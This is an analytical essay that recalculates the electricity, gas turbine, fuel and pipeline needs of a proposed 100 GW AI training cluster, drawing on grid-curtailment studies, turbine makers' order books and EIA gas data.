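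For each region, the researchers took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 and set two ceilings, the highest summer demand and the highest winter demand in those nine years. They reasoned that a system that had met those peaks could meet them again. They then added a constant new load to every hour. Whenever the total passed the ceiling, the new load had to cut its use by the excess. For example, if a region had a ceiling of 100 GW and existing demand of 95 GW, a new 10 GW load would have to halve its use for that hour.

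The curtailment rate is the energy cut from the new load's use in a year, divided by the energy it would use running at full power all year. Norris and colleagues increased the load until the average rate over the nine years reached a chosen limit.

| Curtailment limit | New load, all regions | Hours a year with some curtailment | Average length of each event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
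| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

The hour counts are averages across the regions. In 88% of those hours, the new load could keep at least half its power, and in 60% it could keep three-quarters.

Taken at face value, the result for the 0.5% limit means existing plants could run 98 GW of new computing if it cut its electricity use each year by the equivalent of 44 hours at full power. That is almost exactly the size of Aschenbrenner's cluster, but the capacity is scattered across the country. PJM has the most, at 18 GW, followed by MISO in the Midwest at 15 GW, and ERCOT and the central SPP grid at 10 GW each. No region could power even a 30 GW cluster at this limit, though PJM and MISO together could just about do so if they gave it all their spare capacity.

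Norris and colleagues call this a first-order estimate and say it isn't an accurate measure of how much load the system can add. It leaves out transmission, so a cluster could stay below the regional ceiling and still overload nearby lines. It also leaves out how quickly plants can start, stop and change output. The study is cautious in other respects, such as leaving out the reserves that planners hold above past peaks.

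The estimate is probably too high for two more reasons. First, the study applies the summer ceiling to April, May, September and October, and the winter ceiling to March and November. Operators tend to schedule maintenance for those months, when demand is low, so they can't supply as much power in April as they do at a July peak. Second, a past peak shows only what the system could supply at that hour and in that weather. A grid that met record demand on a sunny afternoon may not be able to supply as much after dark, and this problem grows as the grid relies more on solar.

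Events since 2024 also show that spare capacity can disappear. PJM's previous record dated from 2006, outside the study's nine years, so the study's ceiling for PJM should be below that record of 165.6 GW. Demand from existing customers exceeded the record in July 2026. Under the study's rules, a new flexible load in PJM would have had to shut down completely at that hour. Demand in ERCOT also rose well above its 2023 record, and *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that weekly average peaks there stayed above a record from that year for six weeks. But Texas met that demand comfortably, so its true ceiling has evidently risen. The study's regional figures are now out of date, with some too high and others too low.

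### Whether a training cluster could put up with it

Training is easier to interrupt than most computing. A training run can save its progress and continue later, whereas someone using a chatbot wants an answer at once. Norris and colleagues describe training as deferrable for this reason, and note that Google has already cut non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in several regions. A training run can also use less power by slowing its chips. One Bitcoin mining company in Texas has at times cut its load by 95%, and in one month it earned more from doing so than from mining.

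With curtailment of 0.5%, a cluster would lose the equivalent of about 44 hours of computing a year. Even if all 44 hours fell within one 100-day training run, the run would take about 2% longer. A 100 GW cluster would cost $650 billion to $750 billion a year to own and run, so the idle time would be worth $3 billion to $4 billion a year. A developer that could start a month earlier by accepting curtailment would gain more computing time than it would lose in 15 years.

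The 0.5% is an average over nine years, however, and a bad year could be much worse. Spreading the cluster across regions is also difficult because training usually keeps all the chips synchronized, so a shortage at one site can hold up the others. Each region would have its 177 hours at different times, so a cluster spanning many regions could be interrupted for far more hours than any single region. The developer would need software that lets the remaining sites keep training, or backup power at each site.

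Backup power would let training continue, but the developer would be building some of its own generation rather than relying on existing plants. Much of that generation might be diesel. The Nicholas Institute, which published the Duke study, notes reported concerns that data centres would run their diesel generators more often if grid operators cut off their power at peaks. These disconnections last about two hours on average, so batteries could cover many of the shorter ones.

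Sudden changes in load are a problem for the grid too. In July 2026, a transmission fault in Northern Virginia led data centres to move more than 3 GW to backup generators within seconds, according to Nieboer. PJM, the regional grid operator, had to handle the sudden drop in demand and its later return. A 100 GW cluster would have to reduce its load gradually and under grid operators' control.

It would also need an agreement on a scale that nobody has tried. The cluster would be larger than all the US programmes that pay customers to cut their use combined. In 2023 these had 33 GW registered in wholesale markets and 31 GW with local utilities, possibly with some overlap. Data centres have mostly stayed out of them because their contracts promise uninterrupted service and the payments are small. A developer facing a years-long wait for a grid connection has a much better reason to join.

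The main difficulty is that existing plants will keep this spare capacity only if new supply keeps up with everyone else's demand. New factories and data centres will reduce it if too few plants are built to serve them. Norris and colleagues cite a federal outlook in which peak demand grows by 128 GW by 2029, more than the 98 GW of spare capacity they found at the 0.5% limit. In PJM, the region where they found the most, the last two auctions suggest that new supply is already falling behind. Flexibility could get part of a cluster running sooner and reduce the number of plants needed for the peak, but most of a 100 GW cluster would still depend on new plants.

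## Gas power plants and the supply of turbines

A gas turbine works much like a jet engine. It compresses air, burns gas in it and sends the hot exhaust past blades that turn a generator. In a simple-cycle plant, the exhaust then escapes with most of the fuel's energy. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to boil water, and the steam drives a second turbine.

Large combined-cycle plants turn more than 60% of the energy in their fuel into electricity, according to Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025) in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis. They say these plants are 50% to 80% more efficient than simple-cycle turbines, which implies that the latter are about 33% to 40% efficient. A good turbine turns about 40 of every 100 units of energy in the gas into electricity, and the steam stage adds another 20, so steam provides about a third of a combined-cycle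 plant's output.

The steam stage makes the plant slower to start and slower to build. An aircraft-derived turbine can go from cold to full output in five to ten minutes, while a combined-cycle plant needs half an hour or more. A large combined-cycle plant takes 24 to 30 months to build, install and test, while crews can have a small simple-cycle turbine running within weeks of its arrival on a truck. A training cluster runs day and night, so it would benefit a lot from the fuel savings and rarely need a quick start. Combined-cycle plants are therefore the natural choice if the developer can wait for them.

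### How many plants it would take

The Orange County Advanced Power Station in Texas is a 1,158 MW combined-cycle plant. Producing 100 GW would take about 86 plants of that size, not counting any reserve for repairs and breakdowns.

Suppose a 1 GW data centre has no grid connection and runs on *n* units of 100 MW, each available 95% of the time. If the units fail independently, the chance that exactly *k* are available is C(*n*, *k*) × 0.95^*k* × 0.05^(*n*−*k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* units from *n*. Summing this from *k* = 10 to *n* gives the share of hours with full power.

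| Units | Capacity | Hours with full power | Hours short each year | Energy lost each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 GW | 59.9% | 3,515 | 5% |
| 11 | 1.1 GW | 89.8% | 893 | 1.2% |
| 12 | 1.2 GW | 98.0% | 171 | 0.2% |
| 13 | 1.3 GW | 99.7% | 27 | 0.03% |
| 14 | 1.4 GW | 99.96% | 4 | under 0.01% |

The US grid has averaged 99.93% availability over the past ten years. To match that, a site with a 1 GW load would need 14 generating units of 100 MW each, or 40% more capacity than load. One hundred such sites would need 140 GW of capacity.

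A training cluster could probably manage with less, since it can slow its chips by a tenth when one more unit is out of service than the plant can spare. Pandey and colleagues add that large clusters of chips break down often anyway. At the running costs worked out earlier of $6.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year per gigawatt, the twelfth unit would prevent the loss of $63 million to $73 million of computing a year. It would cost perhaps $150 million to $200 million, so it would pay for itself in two or three years. The thirteenth would save only $12 million to $14 million a year and take more than a decade to pay for itself. On these assumptions, an isolated training site should have about 1.2 GW of plant for each gigawatt of load.

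An isolated site needs less spare capacity when its generating units are small. With 5 MW engines, a 1 GW site needs only about 12% extra capacity to carry its full load 99.96% of the time, because each failure removes so little power. With 500 MW blocks, which are closer to the size of a modern combined-cycle unit, two blocks would carry the full load only 90% of the time, and three would carry it 99.3% of the time. Reaching 99.95% would take four blocks, or twice the load. Combined-cycle units, the most fuel-efficient machines, are therefore the hardest to use at an isolated site.

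Sharing the reserve among sites would solve most of this problem. If transmission lines let any plant serve any site, the fleet would need 1,000 working units of 100 MW at any moment. About 1,075 to 1,080 units would provide that with the same reliability as 13 or 14 at a single site. The reserve falls to 7% or 8% because an unusually large share of a thousand units is very unlikely to fail at once.

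Real projects show a similar spread. For a 200 MW data centre, Pandey and colleagues describe a fleet of 26 engines totalling 286 MW and an alternative of nine aircraft-derived turbines totalling 270 MW. The turbine fleet might need ten or eleven machines in a hot climate, where turbines lose output. Socrates South, a plant in Ohio that the pipeline company Williams is building for Meta, has 306 MW of turbines and engines to deliver 200 MW. At a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, the power company VoltaGrid is installing 2.3 GW of small engines for 1.4 GW of computing. Most of that difference is for cooling at peak, and only 10% to 17% is reserve. Aschenbrenner's 100 GW already includes cooling, so the comparable figure is the 10% to 17% reserve.

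All these calculations assume that failures are independent, which is their weak point. A winter storm can freeze wells and pipelines and stop many gas plants at once, and spare turbines don't help without fuel. The grid operator PJM allows for this by counting a gas plant at 78% of its nameplate capacity, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. By that standard, 100 GW of firm power requires 128 GW of gas plants.

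A range of 108 to 140 GW therefore seems reasonable, or 93 to 121 plants the size of the Orange County plant. With the same reserves, a cluster of 30 to 40 GW would need 32 to 56 GW, or 28 to 48 such plants.

### What the plants would cost

Situational Awareness estimates $100 billion for power plants, based on a price of just under $1,000 per kilowatt. That price now looks much too low, and the estimate also leaves out reserve capacity.

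Pandey and colleagues put the full cost of small industrial turbines at $1,500 to $1,800 per kilowatt in December 2025, and of aircraft-derived turbines at $1,700 to $2,000. These figures show how much of the old budget the machines alone would now take, though they aren't direct guides to the price of a large combined-cycle plant, which gains from its scale but also needs a boiler, a steam turbine and a cooling system. In *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, and Romeo Dean, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, make a rough conversion of $100 billion of turbine sales to roughly 100 GW, or $1,000 per kilowatt. The first order for a new turbine from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company, also implies about $1,000 per kilowatt for the hardware, before shipping, installation and the rest of the plant.

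Prices have kept rising. Teleborsa's *GE Vernova rivede al rialzo guidance 2026* (2026) reports that the operating margin of GE Vernova, one of the three largest turbine makers, rose to 15.4% in the third quarter of 2026 from 8.1% a year earlier, helped by higher prices. At Siemens Energy, its German rival, annual profit from gas equipment and services rose by €1.1 billion, according to dpa's *Extremer Gewinnsprung bei Siemens Energy* (2026). A sensible test should therefore include prices well above 2025 levels.

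| Cost per kilowatt | Fleet of 108 GW | Fleet of 140 GW |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $108 billion | $140 billion |
| $1,500 | $162 billion | $210 billion |
| $2,000 | $216 billion | $280 billion |
| $3,000 | $324 billion | $420 billion |

At $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt, the plants would cost 1.6 to 2.8 times what Aschenbrenner estimated. At $3,000, they could cost more than four times as much. The data centres would cost about $3 trillion, so even the highest figure in the table would add only 14%. His price was much too low, but his conclusion that the plants would cost far less than the cluster still holds.

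For a cluster of 30 to 40 GW, the plants would cost $49 billion to $112 billion at $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt. His figure of $100 billion happens to be about right for the cluster his chip count would probably need.

### How long the wait is

Aschenbrenner's figure of two years to build a combined-cycle plant is close to the 24 to 30 months that Pandey and colleagues give, and CSIS says a gas plant can take as little as a year. But a developer also has to get the turbines, and CSIS concluded in 2025 that a project ordering its equipment then was unlikely to be running before 2030.

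The queue for turbines has grown a lot since then. GE Vernova publishes the worldwide total of its firm orders and slot reservations, in which customers pay to hold a place on the production schedule.

| Date | GE Vernova's gas equipment under contract |
|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 55 GW |
| End of September 2025 | 62 GW |
| End of December 2025 | 83 GW |
| End of March 2026 | 100 GW |
| End of June 2026 | 116 GW |
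| End of December 2026 (forecast) | at least 130 GW |

The first two figures come from GE Vernova (2025), and the rest come from the company's later quarterly results: GE Vernova for December, GE Vernova (2026) for March and GE Vernova (2026) for June. The company also raised its year-end forecast from at least 110 GW in April to 125 GW in July and 130 GW in late October, as dpa-AFX's *GE Vernova wächst weiter rasant* (2026) reports. The June total was already about as large as the whole fleet that a 100 GW cluster would need.

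In the year to June 2026 the total rose by 61 GW, even after subtracting deliveries. GE Vernova was only due to reach an output of 20 GW a year in the third quarter of 2026, and it plans to reach 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If output rises steadily between those dates, the company will make about 103 GW from 2027 to 2030, and the 130 GW it expects to have under contract would take until late 2031 to build. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 by July 2026, which is consistent with this estimate.

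A developer who joined that queue now would get its turbines in 2031. It could prepare the site in the meantime, but most assembly and testing can only happen after delivery, so a large combined-cycle plant would probably start operating in 2032 or 2033. The two-year figure is reasonably accurate for construction but far too short for the full time from order to electricity.

Buyers can't easily turn to the other large makers. Siemens Energy planned in late 2025 to raise its output from about 20 GW a year to more than 30 GW by 2028 to 2030. It has since reported a total order book of €164 billion, which includes grid equipment and wind turbines as well as gas. cash.ch's *Siemens Energy will Tempo nach Rekordjahr hoch halten* (2026) describes gas as the main source of the company's new orders. The gas division took €32.8 billion of orders in the year to September 2026, up 45.9%, according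 to the Turkish market report *Bir yılda 4,1 milyar Euro net kâr! Siemens Energy rekor kırdı* (2026). These figures are in euros, so they don't show how many gigawatts are on order.

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, the third large maker, told investors in 2025 that it would increase production of gas turbines and combined-cycle equipment by 30%. Bloomberg had reported a plan to double capacity by 2027, but Pandey and colleagues could not confirm this from the company's earnings calls. Doosan Enerbility of South Korea has also begun making large, efficient turbines and won a 1.9 GW order to supply xAI, but one new producer adds little at this scale.

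### Whether the gigawatts include steam

It is unclear whether the makers' figures include steam turbines as well as gas turbines. A 1,158 MW combined-cycle plant gets roughly 770 MW from its gas turbines and the rest from steam. GE Vernova's 20 GW a year could therefore supply 30 GW of combined-cycle plants if that figure includes only gas turbines, but only 20 GW if it includes steam turbines too.

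GE Vernova describes its production target as "annual gas turbine output", which suggests that it excludes steam turbines. It describes its order book more loosely as "gas equipment", and doesn't define either measure. If the measures exclude steam turbines, a fleet of 108 to 140 GW would need 72 to 93 GW of the equipment they count, assuming it consists entirely of combined-cycle plants. If they include steam turbines, it would need the full 108 to 140 GW.

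Timing makes the comparison worse, because a large plant's turbines should arrive by about the end of 2028 if it is to run by the end of 2030. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy would make around 95 GW in 2027 and 2028 combined, if each expands steadily towards its target and Siemens Energy reaches 30 GW only in 2030. A 100 GW cluster would need 76% to 98% of that output on the favourable reading, and more than all of it on the other. Mitsubishi's production would help, but all three companies also sell to the rest of the world. Some of their turbines wouldn't suit an American plant, since large turbines for the 50-hertz grids of Europe and much of Asia run at the wrong speed for a 60-hertz system.

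US customers placed 41% of Siemens Energy's orders by value in its latest financial year. If they got the same share of both companies' turbines, the United States would receive about 39 GW in those two years, enough for about 58 GW of combined-cycle plants. All the country's utilities and data centres would have to share that supply, which is too small for a 100 GW cluster. It could power a cluster of 30 or 40 GW, but only if that cluster took more than half of the turbines, and perhaps nearly all of them.

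GE shipped more than 60 GW of gas turbines in 2001, when the newly deregulated US power industry was building many plants, and Siemens shipped more than 20 GW the next year. The target of 30 GW in 2030 is about half of GE's old record. The industry therefore has no fixed physical limit near its present output. But GE Vernova may not be able to return to 60 GW quickly, because the older turbines were less advanced and the factories and workforce that made them shrank long ago.

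### Engines, aircraft-derived turbines and fuel cells

Developers who can't wait until the 2030s are buying smaller machines and installing them at their data centres. Pandey and colleagues found twelve suppliers that had each won more than 400 MW of orders from US data centres. They say the supplier with equipment available soonest tends to win, almost regardless of its other qualities. Meta's plant at Socrates South combines four models of turbine and engine, apparently because those were the ones Williams could get.

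| Equipment | Size of each unit | Full cost per kilowatt | Wait for equipment | Time to install |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft-derived turbine | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks |
| Small industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | weeks |
| Piston engine | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | up to 10 months for the larger ones |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | – | weeks |

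These December 2025 figures are from Pandey and colleagues, who said that costs and waiting times were rising for every type. Renting can be faster. xAI rented turbines and truck-mounted engines for its first Colossus data centre in Memphis and had it running within months. By the end of 2025, it had put more than 500 MW of turbines near its data centres. Buyers can also look for used machines, and ProEnergy builds generators around engine cores from old Boeing 747s. But the supply of rental machines and retired jet engines is limited.

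For the developer, getting power sooner can be worth the price. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of AI computing can earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year. A one-gigawatt aircraft-derived plant costs $2 billion at $2,000 per kilowatt, so starting about two months earlier would bring in enough revenue to equal its purchase price, though that revenue must also cover fuel, chips and other expenses. Once a grid connection or a combined-cycle plant is ready, the small turbines can stay on as the reserve.

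The drawbacks grow with the size of the project. Simple-cycle turbines burn 50% to 80% more gas than combined-cycle plants for the same electricity. Piston engines perform better than turbines at part load and cope well with heat and dust, but they need frequent maintenance. Supplying 100 GW would require 20,000 engines of 5 MW each to be running at any moment. If each needs a minor service every 2,000 hours of operation, that amounts to about 240 services a day. This workload would be ordinary for a large industry spread over enough sites, but heavy for a single project.

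On-site plants also have to handle a load that can jump or fall by megawatts in less than a second as thousands of chips start and stop calculating together. On the grid, the inertia of many large generators absorbs some of these swings. An isolated site has to absorb them itself, for example with batteries, as xAI does, or with heavy flywheels. The site also needs an air-pollution permit, which can take a year or more even in Texas. After Tennessee proved too slow, xAI built a gigawatt-scale plant just across the border in Mississippi.

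Fuel cells avoid much of the permitting trouble because they don't burn the gas. They extract hydrogen from it and react the hydrogen with oxygen, which releases carbon dioxide but very little other pollution. Bloom Energy, the main supplier, sells cells that turn about 49% to 57% of the gas's energy into electricity, not far below a large combined-cycle plant. They cost about twice as much as turbines or engines, and the stacks at their core last only five or six years. At the end of 2025, the largest plants of this type had capacities of only tens of megawatts.

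Production of all these machines is small beside the load. The three most ambitious expansion plans that Pandey and colleagues found were these:

- Bloom Energy said it could reach 2 GW of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026.
- Boom Supersonic aims to make 0.2 GW of its turbine in 2027, 1 GW in 2028 and 2 GW in 2029, but it was still testing the engine in December 2025. Crusoe, the developer of Stargate Abilene, has already booked the first 1.2 GW.
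- Caterpillar plans to make two and a half times as much turbine capacity in 2030 as in 2024. Its Solar brand averaged only about 0.6 GW a year from 2020 to 2024, so this would bring it to about 1.5 GW. It also plans to double its production of engines.

If all three companies met their targets, and Boom's output stayed at 2 GW in 2030, they would make about 18 GW of turbines and fuel cells from 2027 to 2030. Engines and the big three's own aircraft-derived turbines would add to this, perhaps by a lot. For example, the ship-engine maker Wärtsilä had 800 MW of contracts with US data centres. But it planned to expand only gradually, and the largest order for on-site gas power anywhere was 2.3 GW, for OpenAI and Oracle in Texas. Small machines could supply a useful part of a 30 to 40 GW cluster by 2030, but they seem unlikely to supply most of a 100 GW one.

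### Paying the makers to expand

Patel and Dean argue that AI companies could pay to end shortages like this one. Turbine makers hesitate to build factories that need decades of demand to pay off. They expanded heavily in the boom around 2000, and the crash that followed left them with huge overcapacity. AI companies lose money every month that expensive chips sit without power, so they could offer turbine makers margins high enough for a few years of sales to cover the cost of a new factory, whatever happened to demand afterwards.

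The cited figures suggest that buyers could easily afford to pay turbine makers to expand production. The three largest makers expected to earn about $100 billion from gas turbines over five years, and their combined capital spending across all divisions was only about $5 billion a year. If buyers paid $200 billion instead, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of that spending. Power generation is about 7% of the cost of a data centre, so buyers could afford to pay double for it, though the increase would be substantial.

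Patel and Dean probably understate how many turbines the $100 billion represents. They equate it with 100 GW, but GE Vernova alone now plans to make about that much capacity in four years. The argument doesn't depend on this figure, because owning and running a 100 GW cluster would cost $54 billion to $62 billion a month, most of it for equipment that loses value whether or not it has power. If the chips were otherwise ready, spending an extra $100 billion on turbines would be worthwhile if it let the cluster start just two months earlier.

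The past year partly tested the idea, since prices rose sharply and customers paid large sums in advance. At Siemens Energy, customer advances and new capacity reservations helped raise free cash flow before tax from €4.66 billion to €8.8 billion. The makers did respond, and GE Vernova raised its highest announced target from 24 GW a year in late 2025 to 30 GW by July 2026. But that is an increase of only a quarter in a year when its contracts more than doubled, and it comes in 2030.

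Lack of money can't be holding the makers back now. GE Vernova had $13.1 billion in cash at the end of June and returned $3.9 billion to shareholders in the first half of the year. In October it agreed to buy Trench Group, a maker of high-voltage grid equipment, for $9 billion. Siemens Energy plans to buy back another €9 billion of its own shares by 2030. The industry was spending $5 billion a year on factories, so these sums would pay for a great deal of factory space. The companies seem to prefer fuller order books and higher prices to the risk of another glut, so a buyer who only offered more per turbine might just add to their profits. The buyer would do better to pay for the factory itself or guarantee purchases for many years.

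Even then, the money would have to reach the turbine makers' suppliers. Turbine blades spin in gas hot enough to weaken ordinary metals, so foundries grow many of them as single crystals of nickel alloy. Only four Western companies make most of these parts, and they also supply civil and military jet engines. They are far smaller than GE Vernova or Siemens Energy and would suffer most if they expanded for an AI boom that ended. They also need more skilled workers and scarce materials such as rhenium and yttrium, and China restricts exports of yttrium. Moving the finished core of a large turbine, which weighs 300 to 500 tons, requires special barges, railcars and trailers.

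Patel and Dean think labour may be the worst shortage. Stargate Abilene has more than 5,000 workers for 1.2 GW. At that rate, building 100 GW of data centres at once would take about 417,000 workers, while the whole country has 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers. Higher pay would attract people from other jobs, and building in stages would reduce the number needed at any one time. But the power plants would compete with the data centres for many of the same electricians, welders and crane operators.

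Paying for expansion also leaves little time to meet a 2030 deadline. Turbines for a large plant need to leave the factory by about the end of 2028, so any new investment would have roughly two years to produce results. GE Vernova needs about that long just to go from 20 to 24 GW a year. A buyer could get turbines faster by paying for ones that others have already reserved. At $1,000 per kilowatt, paying double for 72 to 93 GW would cost an extra $72 billion to $93 billion, about 3% of the price of the cluster. Some holders of reservations would surely sell, but many of the others are utilities that need the plants to supply their own customers, or AI companies that would lose just as much from a delay and could afford to match the offer.

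## Gas supply: wells, pipelines and competing buyers

A cubic foot of natural gas holds about 1,037 British thermal units (Btu) of heat, or 0.304 kilowatt-hours. A 100 GW cluster uses 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours a day, so a plant that turned all the heat into electricity would need 7.9 billion cubic feet a day (bcf/d). Real plants need more:

gas needed in bcf/d = 7.9 ÷ efficiency

In its November 2026 outlook, EIA puts this year's US output of dry gas (what remains after processors remove the heavier liquids) at 113.0 bcf/d.

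| Efficiency | Gas for 100 GW | Share of 2026 US output | Gas for 30–40 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% (combined-cycle) | 14.4 bcf/d | 13% | 4.3–5.7 bcf/d |
| 43% (Aschenbrenner's 0.13 kWh per cubic foot) | 18.5 bcf/d | 16% | 5.5–7.4 bcf/d |
| 33% (simple-cycle) | 23.9 bcf/d | 21% | 7.2–9.6 bcf/d |

The plants listed at 55% efficiency in the first row are the same ones that manufacturers rate at about 60%. Manufacturers usually leave the heat that escapes in the exhaust as water vapour out of the fuel's energy content, while the 0.304 figure includes it.

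Each gigawatt therefore takes between 0.14 and 0.24 bcf/d. NCEA's *The Rise of AI*, a study from a think tank that favours gas, estimates that 55 GW of data centres would need roughly 10 bcf/d. That is 0.18 bcf/d per gigawatt, almost exactly the figure in the middle row. Large combined-cycle plants ordered now would arrive too late for 2030, so a cluster built by then would run mostly on less efficient machines, and its fuel use would probably fall between the middle and bottom rows.

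### The gas Appalachia already produces

Aschenbrenner says the Marcellus and Utica, two shale formations under Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia, produce around 36 bcf/d of gas, enough for just under 150 GW with ordinary generators or 250 GW with combined-cycle plants. His figures are correct. EIA's *Drilling Productivity Report* (2024) put the region's output at 35.97 bcf/d in May 2024, the month before he published. Burning that much gas releases heat at a rate of 456 GW, which gives 150 GW of electricity at 33% efficiency and 251 GW at 55%.

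The region's gas resource is large, but households, factories, power plants and exporters already use everything it produces. The cluster would have to take 40% to 66% of that output from them, so the argument that the region could supply the cluster depends on new wells.

### Wells and rigs

Aschenbrenner estimates that the cluster needs about 1,200 new wells, each producing 0.01 bcf/d. Together they would supply 12 bcf/d, enough for 100 GW only if the plants were 66% efficient, which no gas plant is. The cluster would need about 1,440 wells of that size at 55% efficiency, 1,850 at his own figure of 0.13 kWh per cubic foot, and 2,390 at 33% efficiency.

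He then assumes that a drilling rig completes three wells a month, so that 40 rigs could drill all 1,200 in ten months. Rigs in Appalachia were slower than that in 2025, drilling 22.1 wells each, or 1.8 a month, according to EIA data. But new wells there produce more gas than he assumed. Companies brought about 65 into production each month in 2025, which added 1.17 bcf/d a month, or 0.018 bcf/d per well. His two errors almost cancel, so his figures imply that a rig adds 0.030 bcf/d of new production a month, close to the 0.033 implied by EIA's.

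Situational Awareness is much further off on the number of wells needed to keep production up. The cluster would burn 12 bcf/d, or 365 bcf a month. At the lifetime yield of about 20 bcf per well given in a footnote, replacing that gas would take about 18 new wells a month, nine times the footnote's figure of two. Drilling them would take six rigs at three wells a month each, or ten at the pace in EIA's data, compared with the single rig in the footnote.

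The estimate of 20 bcf per well is a little high but reasonable. Appalachia produced about 13,400 bcf in 2025 while companies drilled roughly 800 wells, and its output has been fairly flat for several years. If the new wells are replacing what the region extracts, each has to yield about 17 bcf. Older wells yielded far less. Staub (2015) gave an average of 1.9 bcf for the Marcellus and 8.0 bcf for the best part of Susquehanna County in Pennsylvania. Companies have since drilled much longer horizontal wells, but the fourfold gap between the average and the best area is still a reason for caution, because a rush of drilling could push companies onto poorer ground.

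### How quickly the wells decline

Even with the division corrected, lifetime yield is the wrong test, because a shale well produces much of its gas early. Output from a group of new wells starts falling long before their reserves run out. JPT's *IEA Upstream Spending Must Remain High To Offset Faster Decline Rates* reports an International Energy Agency estimate that US shale output would drop by more than 35% in one year if companies stopped investing, and by a further 15% in the next. A cluster supplied entirely by new wells would lose its gas faster, because US shale fields include many old wells whose output now declines more slowly.

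EIA models this by fitting a curve to each well's monthly production. The curve is hyperbolic at first, meaning that the rate of decline itself slows with time, and once the decline has eased to 10% a year it stays there until the well is 30 years old. A simple version of the early part is:

output after *t* years = initial output ÷ (1 + *D* × *t*)

Suppose a well starts at 18 million cubic feet a day, as the new Appalachian wells do, and *D* is 1.5. Its output falls by 60% in the first year and is down 75% after two. It averages 11 million cubic feet a day in its first year, close to Aschenbrenner's 0.01 bcf/d, and yields about 15.5 bcf in 30 years. The value of *D* is illustrative, but it gives a lifetime yield near the 17 bcf that the region's totals imply.

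With wells like this, 40 extra rigs would have to drill about 1,700 wells over about two years to reach the 14.4 bcf/d that efficient plants need. If drilling then stopped, those wells' output would fall by 43% within a year.

| | Aschenbrenner | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Gas for 100 GW | 12 bcf/d | 14.4 bcf/d |
| Wells to reach it | 1,200 | about 1,700 |
| Time with 40 rigs | 10 months | about 2 years |
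| Rigs to maintain it in the first year | 1 | about 25 |
| Rigs to maintain it in the third year | 1 | about 20 |

So the maintenance estimate is too low by a factor of 20 or more, but the job is still modest for the industry. Appalachia had 36 rigs at work in the second quarter of 2026. Another 40 would bring it to 76, slightly below the 80 or so that Aschenbrenner gives for the Marcellus in 2019, and the country has more than 500. Companies also had 677 Appalachian wells that were drilled but not yet producing. These would provide a partial head start, although companies always keep some in reserve. The cluster would need about 65 extra rigs for two years if its plants were 33% efficient. A cluster of 30 to 40 GW on combined-cycle plants would need only 12 to 16.

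Drilling isn't the obstacle, even after every correction, because the region already drills on this scale every year. New wells added 14 bcf/d to Appalachian production over the course of 2025, roughly what the cluster would use, though declining output from existing wells offset 13 bcf/d of that. EIA data show that Appalachian output has also grown this fast before, from 7.8 bcf/d in 2012 to 22.1 bcf/d in 2016.

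Aschenbrenner's supporting claim that continuing the past decade's growth in gas production could power several trillion-dollar data centres needs qualifying. His footnote doubles the 70 bcf/d of shale gas that the country produced in 2020, and another 70 bcf/d would indeed run almost four clusters. But the EIA puts shale output at 91.6 bcf/d in the second quarter of 2026, which is growth of about 4.6% a year. At that rate, output would take around 15 years to double.

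### Pipelines out of Appalachia

Appalachia could produce much more gas than it does. RBN Energy's *Don't Stop Believin'* reports that the region has massive reserves, but that local demand, pipeline capacity out of the region and gas prices have kept output between 34 and 36 bcf/d in recent years. Output had grown from under 2 bcf/d to more than 33 bcf/d in the 2010s. EIA's *U.S. natural gas production reached a new record in 2025* (2026) also attributes the slowdown to a shortage of pipelines.

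Companies' drilling choices are good evidence for this. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, they raised the number of rigs in the Haynesville, a shale formation in Louisiana and Texas, from 31 to 59, while the number in Appalachia went from 35 to 36. Yet the Haynesville is harder to drill. Its gas lies 10,500 to 13,500 feet down, compared with 4,000 to 8,500 feet for the average Appalachian well, and by mid-2026 each rig there was adding only about half as much new gas as a rig in Appalachia. Producers accept these drawbacks because the Haynesville is close to customers, namely the export terminals and factories of the Gulf Coast.

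The latest big pipeline out of Appalachia is the Mountain Valley Pipeline, which runs from West Virginia into Virginia and can carry about 2 bcf/d. Federal regulators let it start operating in June 2024. The region's output grew by only 0.05 bcf/d in 2024 and by 1.1 bcf/d in 2025. EIA attributes the larger increase to the pipeline and higher prices. Carrying 14.4 bcf/d would take seven more pipelines of that size, or twelve if the plants are 33% efficient. A cluster of 30 to 40 GW would need two or three.

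How long the pipelines would take depends mostly on permits. NCEA says crews can lay 500 miles of gas pipeline in 12 to 18 months, compared with two to four years for an electric transmission line, but it leaves out permitting. Work on the Mountain Valley pipeline, which is about 300 miles long, began in 2018 and was meant to finish within the year, but lawsuits and permit disputes stretched it to six years. If seven such projects each took six years, the gas would arrive after 2030. If each took 18 months to build, plus about a year for approvals, the pipelines would be ready well before any large turbines ordered today. Aschenbrenner's description of the barriers as "entirely self-made" fits the evidence well here.

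### Building next to the wells

A developer can avoid long pipelines by building data centres where the gas is, since moving data out of Appalachia is much easier than moving gas. RBN Energy lists data centres inside the region, new pipelines and demand from exporters among the things that might get production growing again. A site with its own power plant would also avoid relying on PJM's overstretched grid.

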